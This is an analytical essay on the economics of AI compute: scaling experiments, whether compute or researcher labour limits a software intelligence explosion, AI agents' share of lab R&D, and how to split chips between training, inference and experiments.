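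MiniMax may have run into both errors when it tried a form of attention that needs less compute. It combined some layers of ordinary ("full") attention with Lightning Attention, in which the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Sun says that in small tests this hybrid scored as well as full attention on the benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several steps.

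MiniMax then developed a test for this weakness that took less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun didn't know whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. MiniMax chose full attention for M2.

The company had also tried sliding-window attention, in which some parts of the model use only recent text. Performance fell as texts got longer. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports a drop from 90 to 72 points on one long-text task. The test was flawed because MiniMax had converted a model that was already partly trained. Sun concluded that the model had learned to search the whole text early in pre-training and could hardly unlearn it. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that use sliding windows from the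 start.

Other developers have made such designs work. Sun was surprised by the structure of GPT-OSS, a later open model from OpenAI that uses sliding windows. Wang and colleagues call hybrid designs mainstream and point to OLMo 3, which has three sliding-window layers for every layer of full attention. MiniMax may have dropped a good idea, although the other models could have weaknesses that benchmarks miss. In M3, MiniMax returned to attention that needs less compute than full attention, using a new sparse design.

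### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale has determined most of the progress in training methods. An earlier study had estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold improvement, even after adding generous estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested.

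They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their small experiments, it needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they estimate that it needs 352 times less. Switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training text reduces compute by a further factor of 3.7. Most of the other changes they tested saved less than half the compute, and the proportion saved was about the same at every scale.

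The extrapolation is large, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to 2023 budgets of around 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTM, a serious concern given how sensitive Lourie and colleagues found small models to be. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach's team varied the difference in scaling rates by 25% either way, which makes the general pattern more credible than the figure of 352.

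Gains can also shrink as models grow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports this for repeated or paraphrased text. The paper's extrapolation supports the common rule that training text can be repeated about four times with little loss, but only for models with about 3 billion parameters and a moderate amount of data. Text should be repeated fewer times for larger models. A developer that relies on a small trial could therefore reuse its data too often in the final run.

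When gains depend on scale, a laboratory with few chips benefits less from known improvements because it trains smaller models. It may also never discover other improvements because they look unimpressive in the small tests it can run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, progress in methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than chips improved over a decade.

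Careful work on small models can make up for some of this. Lourie and colleagues revisited whether a transformer should normalise its numbers before or after each processing step, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. (Normalising rescales the numbers to keep them within a manageable range.) They trained models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked the trend at 134 million. Together, these runs used about as much compute as five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

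Normalising first was easier to tune and scaled better within the range tested, as other researchers had concluded. But when each design was allowed its own floor, the other design appeared to overtake it at larger sizes. A small laboratory can use this method to find promising designs with few chips, but it may need a partner with more chips to confirm them.

### Low utilisation and the value of quick access

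The costs above assume that trials keep chips as busy as a final run does, but the failed jobs and waits that Denain and Wu describe usually prevent this. At 10% utilisation, the $190,000 trial would cost $670,000, and the money spent on the final run would pay for 29 trials instead of 100.

New designs are also slow because nobody has optimised the software for them yet. Sun says many forms of attention that require less computation leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused even in training, because memory can't supply data fast enough. Engineers could fix this, but it is rarely worth their time for a single trial. In the example, raising utilisation from 34% to 35% saves $570,000 on the final run but only $5,700 on a trial that costs 1% as much.

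Researchers care about how soon they get their chip-hours as well as how many they get. The 1% trial takes about 96,000 chip-hours at 35% utilisation. A developer with 1,000 chips finishes it in 4 days, and one with 100 chips needs 40. Ten such trials cost both developers the same in rent, but the first can run them one after another in 40 days, using each result to design the next, while the second needs over a year.

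Slow results may also be out of date when they arrive. Sun warns that a test on last month's mixture of training data might give the opposite result today, and a developer with 100 chips would wait more than a month for each test.

Giving researchers quick access to chips costs money, because some chips must be kept free for them. In the example, keeping a tenth of 1,000 chips idle costs $4,800 a day. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so the idle chips cost about as much as the pay of five such scientists. That could easily be worth it for a large research team that would otherwise be waiting.

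### Can followers skip the experiments?

Suppose the leading developer in the example runs 100 trials at $190,000 each, finds ten changes that work, and trains its model. It spends about $39 million in total. A competitor that learns which ten worked can test only those and spend $21 million, 45% less.

Information of this kind spreads through publications, rumours and researchers who change jobs. Even the news that something is possible helps, because competitors then know where to look. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. An academic team with only limited public information came fairly close to its performance within seven months, using about half the compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Similarly, several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took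 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that o1 took ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their models. Leaders also have enough compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and they benefit more from ideas that do. They pay more, so they can attract many of the best researchers. Even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving.

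Epoch AI acknowledges that small developers have some advantages. Because they are short of chips, they look for ways to use less compute, and they lose less if a risky design fails. DeepSeek, for instance, invented a compressed form of attention and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Small developers can also train on a rival's outputs, which Epoch AI considers the most effective way to narrow the gap, though probably not to close it.

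Epoch AI also argues that copying can't have eliminated the need for experiments, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on them than on final runs. This is true, but their spending doesn't show how many experiments copying let them skip. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent about $109 million and Z.ai about $189 million on everything except final runs, compared with roughly $4.5 billion at OpenAI. Some of that difference must be due to what MiniMax and Z.ai learned from others, and some is due to their models being less capable.

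Differences in efficiency between developers are more direct evidence that know-how spreads slowly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level differs by a factor of up to 61 between developers. Improvements shared by the whole industry reduced this compute by a factor of only 7.5 over the period studied. If competitors could copy methods easily, the gaps between them should be smaller. However, efficiency also varied a lot among models from the same developer, so part of the factor of 61 may come from specialisation or luck.

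Copied ideas also need testing. Sun reports that a design can behave very differently with different data or a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), so the follower in the example would probably need more than one trial for each of its ten ideas. With five trials per idea, it would save only about a quarter of what the leader spent.

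## Judging whether compute or researchers limit progress

An experiment needs chips and someone to think of it, write the code and interpret the result. AI agents now do a growing part of this work, and a developer can start new agents much faster than it can hire people. If research labour became almost free, a developer with a fixed stock of chips might progress much faster, or its researchers, human and AI, might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The value of extra chips for experiments depends on which happens.

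### How a fixed stock of chips sets a ceiling

Economists often use this formula for production from two inputs:

```
Y = (a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r)^(1/r)
```

Here L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and Y is the research effort they produce together, which sets the pace of progress. *a* is the weight of labour, and *r* measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses 2% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if *r* is positive, which puts the elasticity above 1, and complements if *r* is negative.

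When *r* is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so Y cannot exceed (1 − a)^(1/r) × K however much labour is added. If L and K both start at 1 and *a* is 0.5, Y also starts at 1. Its ceiling is then 0.5^(−1) = 2 for r = −1, and 0.5^(−2.5) = about 5.7 for r = −0.4.

| r | Elasticity | Y with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
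| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With r = −0.4, it falls to 2.8 if that weight is two-thirds and rises to 15.6 if it is one-third. A ceiling of 5.7 would still let a developer do nearly six years of research in one year, at least at first. Progress at a constant level of effort would then slow, because ideas tend to get harder to find.

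### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted toward compute between 2014 and 2024, as it became much cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

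A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages stay constant, compute falls to a tenth of its price, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Compute per researcher rose by the square of the price change, so the elasticity is 2. Suppose also that the largest models now take 100 times as much compute to train. An experiment near that size then costs ten times as much as before, but the company still runs the same number per researcher. It hasn't replaced any of these experiments with labour, so the elasticity is 0.

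The first estimate is therefore the relevant one if small experiments remain informative as models grow, and the second is relevant if researchers have to run experiments near frontier scale.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. They took the ratio from press reports on OpenAI's spending in 2024. As an earlier section explained, Epoch AI puts final runs at only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, so much of the reported "training" was probably experimental. An error in the ratio would affect the estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

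The data include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. The baseline result is also less robust than the second. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, although the difference is within the margin of error.

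### When progress feeds on itself

More efficient algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the algorithms again. Whitfill and Wu ask when this loop would keep accelerating without new hardware, an outcome often called a software intelligence explosion. They use this equation:

```
improvement per year = constant × A^φ × Y^λ
```

A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress, and λ is at most 1 because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts. The condition for explosive growth depends on *r*:

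- complements (r < 0): φ > 1
- the middle case (r = 0): φ + aλ > 1
- substitutes (r > 0): φ + λ > 1

If compute and researchers are complements, the ceiling stops Y from growing, so progress can explode only if every improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. But if that were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If compute and researchers are substitutes, an explosion is possible, though Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence on φ and λ as mixed.

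### The case for a weak bottleneck

Epoch AI had argued that complementarity would stop such a loop early. As an example, it cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, which corresponds to r = −0.4 and a ceiling of 5.7.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because companies reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. The figures also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers,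 whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

His main argument is that research needs experiments, and a developer can get more of them from the same chips. Such gains multiply. In the running example, the fleet of 10,000 chips could run about 900 trials a year at 1% of the final run's operations if it did nothing else, or 9,000 if each trial were a tenth as large. If better judgement let researchers rule out two of every three ideas without a trial, those 9,000 trials would cover 27,000 ideas. Algorithms twice as efficient would raise that to 54,000, 60 times the original number.

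If better algorithms multiply the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers, neither input stays fixed. The condition for explosive growth then becomes φ + λ > 1, even if the inputs are complements.

Critics can reply that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments near the frontier. The developer can use them to build a better model with the same compute, and a trial at 1% of that model's size takes as many chips as before. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller trials. He also points out that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed by 2025, even though the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier because the largest training runs had grown faster than the supply of chips.

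This history suggests that near-frontier experiments aren't the only limit on progress. But research staff and total compute both grew enormously over the same decade, so the history is weak evidence about a developer whose compute stays fixed. Small trials can also mislead, as MiniMax found with its hybrid attention.

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he thinks *r* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, because nobody has measured *r*. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference early on. In the table above, the difference is small with 10 times the labour, but with 1,000 times the labour, Y is 10 at *r* = −0.2 and 32 at *r* = 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

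### Objections that don't need a ceiling

Compute can hold back the loop even at r = 0, where the formula has no ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses growth rates in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research compute grows 3.7-fold and research labour 2.3-fold. On those figures, doubling both inputs roughly doubles efficiency. But if AI multiplies only the labour, and compute has two-thirds of the weight, each doubling of labour produces only about a third of a doubling in efficiency, so the loop would weaken with every cycle. If experiments can be run with less compute, as Davidson argues, much of the lost effect would return, so the disagreement again depends on how large an experiment has to be.

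Another objection is that some past gains don't show that more researchers with the same chips would have made comparable progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a developer with fixed chips would have missed much of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most software progress may really come from better data. Agents can help produce data, though, so the point about data is weaker if developers can automate that work.

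Some critics who reject the software explosion still expect rapid change. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to forecast AI at Epoch AI, don't consider an intelligence explosion plausible but expect the economy to eventually double every year or two, according to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own R&D Claude performs. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

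The company derived these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They describe who does the work rather than how much faster the research goes, and Anthropic's figures for speed get smaller as they get closer to research results:

| Measure | Reported figure | Caveat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates productivity |
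| Staff estimates of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times, median of 130 people | Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower |
| Pace of AI research at the company | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast | Anthropic's own judgement |

The caveats in the first two rows come from The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The last row is from Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). So Anthropic has not found that AI has doubled its rate of progress, let alone kept it doubled. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on such surveys. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* cites METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR also thought the earlier report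 overlooked the possibility that progress could speed up greatly before full automation.

The formula predicts roughly this gap between 4 and 2. With half the weight on labour, four times the labour gives 1.6 times the research effort at *r* = −1, 1.8 times at *r* = −0.4 and 2 times at *r* = 0. But these results are too close together to estimate *r* from, especially since the fourfold figure is doubtful.

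OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that a jump in late July came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

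The time agents spend running doesn't show how much useful work they do. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter now runs more experiments than at any time since January 2025. But the company's compute grew considerably over the same period, so the record could be due to more labour or more chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

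Some evidence suggests that AI can make better use of each experiment, as Davidson's argument requires. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its best model's choice of the next step in research sessions with the human's, and the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another test, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours, at a compute cost of about $18,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Agents probably do best on problems like this one, where they can use a score to check whether they are improving.

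### Agents and experiments share the same chips

The formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but AI agents that do research also run on chips. A developer that runs more of these agents has fewer chips left for the experiments they propose.

So far, the agents themselves probably use a small share of Anthropic's chips. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj. If they resembled the example's long sessions, of which 30 fit on 16 H100s, they would occupy about 16,000 H100s. That is 1.3% of the fleet Epoch AI attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025, and the fleet has since grown. Renting those chips for half a year would cost about $140 million, or 2.4% of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's models may need far more memory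 than the example's, and other platforms run agents too, but even ten times as many chips would be 13% of that fleet.

Whether this share should grow depends on *r*. Suppose that agents do all the research, that labour and compute have equal weight, and that half of a developer's chips run agents. Better software then allows each of those chips to supply 100 times as much labour. To get the most research effort from the fleet, the developer would choose the share of chips for agents, *x*, so that:

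```
x ÷ (1 − x) = 100^(r ÷ (1 − r))
```

| r | Best share of chips for agents |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | 9% |
| −0.4 | 21% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

If the inputs are complements, better agents free up chips for experiments, and if they are substitutes, agents use nearly all the chips. In either case, a developer with twice as many chips can double both inputs, which doubles Y. The total value of hardware to a fully automated developer may therefore depend less on *r* than the debate suggests. The kind of hardware the developer needs depends much more on *r*, because experiments need clusters that can train models, whereas agents can also run on inference-only chips.

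OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase isn't evidence that compute and researchers are substitutes, because any developer would start using agents once they became useful. A better test would be whether the share keeps rising as agents get cheaper to run.

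In August, new security restrictions at OpenAI reduced the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests that a shortage of chips had been limiting how many experiments researchers could run. OpenAI doesn't say how valuable the replacement experiments were.

Models of an intelligence explosion often leave out this competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, addresses only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour. It sets aside bottlenecks in training and experiment compute, and leaves the division of compute among all its research roles to future work.

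### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues measure the loop with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, a roughly 15% increase in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by one point. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. The loop therefore sustains an acceleration only if one more point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

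One estimate of how close Anthropic was to the threshold compares two of its models, released more than a year apart, whose scores differ by 16 points. If AI raised research productivity fourfold over that range, as the staff survey suggests, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Anthropic itself judges that research is less than twice as fast, which implies a gain of at most about 4% per point.

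Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate this effect. If a company divides its spending efficiently, the effect of one point equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running research agents, multiplied by the increase in effective labour from one more point. They derive an increase of 0.15 to 0.3 from research published in 2023. To reach the threshold, agents would then have to account for about half of R&D spending if the increase is 0.3, and all of it if the increase is 0.15. With the 2.4% share estimated above for Anthropic, one point adds less than 1%.

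The estimates of 9%, 4% and less than 1% are all below the threshold, but they differ so much that none can be treated as a reliable measurement. The cost-based estimate will be too low if agents are worth much more than they cost and the company hasn't yet expanded their use to match. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

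They also describe how an acceleration might not last. AI may speed up only some kinds of improvement, such as making low-level software faster. If that software already reaches 50% of the chip's potential, even perfect optimisation can only double its speed. Progress would then jump and slow down again unless AI also improved the other parts of the process. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

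### An experiment that could separate the positions

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a still cheaper substitute, asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

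However, doubling the labour would reveal little about *r*. With equal weights, it raises Y to 1.33 at r = −1, 1.38 at r = −0.4, 1.41 at r = 0 and 1.46 at r = 0.5. No survey and hardly any experiment could distinguish these results. With 100 times the labour, Y rises to 2, 3.9, 10 and 30 for the same values of *r*. Nobody could hire people on that scale for a test, but a developer can easily run 1,000 agents instead of 10.

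In the running example, the developer could have 30 teams spend a month trying to reduce the compute needed to train a model. It would randomly assign each team 10, 100 or 1,000 agents and an experiment budget of $19,000 or $190,000. At $1.07 per session-hour, the agents would cost about $8.6 million in total, and the experiments $3.1 million. The developer would then test each team's best ideas in larger models that the team hadn't used. If teams with 1,000 agents did hardly better than teams with 100 on the same experiment budget, compute would be the bottleneck. If they did several times better, labour could replace much of the compute.

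The test should also limit the size of the experiments. All teams would have the same total compute, but some could train models using up to 1% of the operations in the final run, and others only up to 0.01%. If the second group's ideas worked equally well at full size, near-frontier experiments would be unnecessary, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be the better guide. Their second estimate would be better if those ideas failed at full size.

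A month may be too short for agents to learn how to work with so few experiments per researcher, so the result could overstate how much compute limits progress. The result would also apply only to the agents tested, because more capable ones might choose experiments better, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each generation of models.

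## Dividing a fleet among the jobs

A developer with a fixed fleet can give its researchers more chips only by taking them from another job. Economists' rule for such decisions is that the last chip-hour should be worth the same in every job. If the last hour of serving brings in $5 and the last hour of experiments is worth $3, the developer gains $2 by moving an hour from experiments to serving. As it moves more hours, it serves less valuable requests and gives up better experiments, so the gain shrinks until the two values are equal.

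An extra hour of chip time can be worth much more or much less than the average hour. In the running example, a chip brings in $5.90 for each hour sold, after discounts and partner fees, but the developer sells only 60% of its hours, so the average is $3.54. When the developer is turning customers away, one more chip would bring in the full $5.90 an hour, while in the middle of the night it might bring in nothing. The $2 rent doesn't affect the choice of which job gets the chip, since the developer owes it either way.

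An hour of experiments is much harder to value. Take the trial from the section on experiments, which uses 96,000 chip-hours, and suppose that one trial in ten finds a change that makes the next final run 5% cheaper and raises revenue by 1% for a year:

```
saving on the final run: 5% of $19 million = $950,000
extra revenue: 1% of $310 million          = $3.1 million
0.1 × $4.05 million ÷ 96,000 chip-hours    = about $4.20 per chip-hour
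```

On these invented figures, the developer should serve customers at busy times and run experiments at night. But if competitors copy the change and the extra revenue lasts only three months, an hour of experiments is worth $1.80. If one trial in 25 succeeds instead of one in ten, it is worth $1.70. The developer can see at the end of the month what serving earned, but it may never learn what an experiment contributed.

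A provider that refuses a request can also lose all of that customer's later requests. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, gives the uptime of Anthropic's API as 98.95% over 90 days in early 2026, which means it was down for about 23 hours. The founder of one software company said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

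### Paying more for training to make a model cheaper to run

Dividing compute between training and inference is much easier for a single model than for a whole fleet. A developer can train a smaller model on more text until it performs as well as a larger one, which takes more compute during training but less for every answer afterwards. Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text minimises only the training compute, so a developer that expects many users should choose a smaller model and train it on more text.

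Suppose that a model with half the parameters needs four times as much text to match the example's model. Training it takes twice as many operations, and using it takes half as many. (To halve the cost of decode as well, the developer has to shrink the whole model and not only its active part.)

Suppose also that the developer expects to spend $76 million on serving over the model's lifetime. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how its costs change if it spends more than $19 million on training. In the first case, doubling the training cost halves the serving cost. In the second, doubling the training cost cuts the serving cost to a quarter.

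| Training | Serving, if halved | Total | Serving, if quartered | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 76 | 95 | 76 | 95 |
| 28.5 | 50.7 | 79.2 | 33.8 | 62.3 |
| 38 | 38 | 76 | 19 | 57 |
| 57 | 25.3 | 82.3 | 8.4 | 65.4 |
| 76 | 19 | 95 | 4.8 | 80.8 |

In the halving case, training cost times serving cost is always the same (19 × 76 = 38 × 38). Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the cheapest plan spends the same on both. Ege Erdil derived this result in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, along with a general version. Suppose that multiplying training by 10^β lets the developer divide inference by 10^α with no loss of quality. Starting from training cost T and inference cost I, a move of size *x* along this trade-off gives:

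```
total cost = T × 10^(βx) + I × 10^(−αx)
```

If T and I already add up to the smallest possible total, a tiny shift between them leaves that total unchanged, so the extra training, β × T, equals the inference saved, α × I. Training's share of the total is therefore α ÷ (α + β). If ten times as much training cuts inference by a factor of ten, α and β are equal and training gets half. If only about three times as much training (10^0.5) is needed for the same cut, β is 0.5 and α is 1, so training gets two-thirds, or twice as much as inference. The last two columns of the table show this second case.

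The developer doesn't need to know α and β precisely. Spending $28.5 million on training instead of the ideal $38 million raises the total by 4% in the first case and 9% in the second. The rule applies to dollars as well as operations because it involves only multiples.

### Letting a model think longer

A developer can also do the opposite, using less compute for training and more for each answer. The model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and let a checker pick the best. This suits hard questions that few people ask. The developer has to choose the number of parameters before training, but can decide afterward how long the model should think about each question.

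Epoch AI takes its evidence on these trades from a 2023 paper by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated the range over which each technique works. The last column below applies Erdil's formula to their estimates, assuming the rate of exchange is constant across that range.

| Technique | Largest change in training | Matching change in inference | Training's best share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model, trained for longer | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
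| Pruning (removing weights) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | 50% |
| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

All the shares are between about one-third and two-thirds, which supports Erdil's view that neither training nor inference should dominate. In reality, the amount of extra training compute needed to save a given amount of inference compute changes as the model shrinks. A developer who starts with the model size that minimizes training compute can shrink the model slightly with almost no extra training compute, but each further cut requires more, and eventually no amount of training text can make up for the missing parameters. Erdil considers this the most likely way for his result to fail. If developers have used up all the ways to make inference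 more efficient and demand keeps growing, inference will take most of the compute.

The estimates also date from before developers trained models to reason at length, and they include no figure for chains of reasoning, which matter most for today's models.

### Do developers follow the rule?

Erdil began with a rough comparison of the computing OpenAI used for training models and for running them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that its models generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens, a typical amount at the time, takes as many operations as running it on 30 trillion. The two uses therefore came out about equal, although the calculation ignores differences between models.

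The rule compares final training runs with serving, so OpenAI's even split between R&D and serving in 2025 doesn't confirm it, because most R&D compute goes to things other than final runs. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving. By Denain and Wu's shares, MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs and $38 million on serving, and Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs and $9 million on serving in half a year. The periods don't match exactly, but in all three cases the larger amount is less than four times the smaller. This fits Erdil's prediction, but he claims only that neither should be ten times the other, and a range that wide is easy to satisfy.

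Errors in the estimates may explain part of OpenAI's gap. If the two models with the most uncertain costs were at the top of their ranges, final training runs cost about $1.5 billion, close to the cost of serving. OpenAI may also have underestimated demand when it chose the size of its models, or lacked enough good text to train smaller ones for longer.

Growth can't explain the gap. If a developer's serving bill quadruples every year, it trains each model when that bill is much smaller than it will be once the model is in use. If the developer spent equally on training and serving over each model's lifetime, its annual accounts would therefore show more spending on training than on serving. OpenAI's accounts for 2024 showed more spending on serving.

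The rule doesn't cover experiments, because their results can improve every later model. Anthropic gives at least two-thirds of its compute to training, research and internal use, which doesn't violate the rule. Developers should count their own agents, data generation and reinforcement learning rollouts as inference when choosing a model's size, since all of them take less compute with a smaller model. This is a reason to train for longer than customer demand alone would justify.

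### Rationing customers

Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and has had more demand than it could serve, so any chip it gives to research could otherwise be serving customers. It has managed the shortage largely by limiting how much customers can use. When its coding agent, Claude Code, became popular, Anthropic restricted free use and raised some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*. In March 2026 it adjusted its session limits and temporarily offered double usage outside busy hours, according to The Decoder.

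A tighter limit is like a price rise for subscribers, since the same fee buys fewer tokens. Limiting usage only at busy hours is better for both the provider and its customers than limiting it all day, because a request at night doesn't take chips from other customers. But limits can drive customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

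OpenAI was also short of compute, and announced that it would close its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Closing a product is a cruder way to ration compute than limiting use, but it lets a developer favour the customers who pay most per chip-hour.

In May, Anthropic leased SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, said the company was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and ending the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers, effective that day. The new capacity was due within the month. Anthropic raised the limits as soon as it had secured more chips, so another hour of serving must still have been highly valuable.

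### Using the quiet hours

Customer demand rises during the working day and falls at night, so a developer can use the same chips to serve customers by day and run research at night. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this with Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Most of the chips run inference, but Anthropic uses some of them for training in the evening and pauses those runs when customers return in the daytime.

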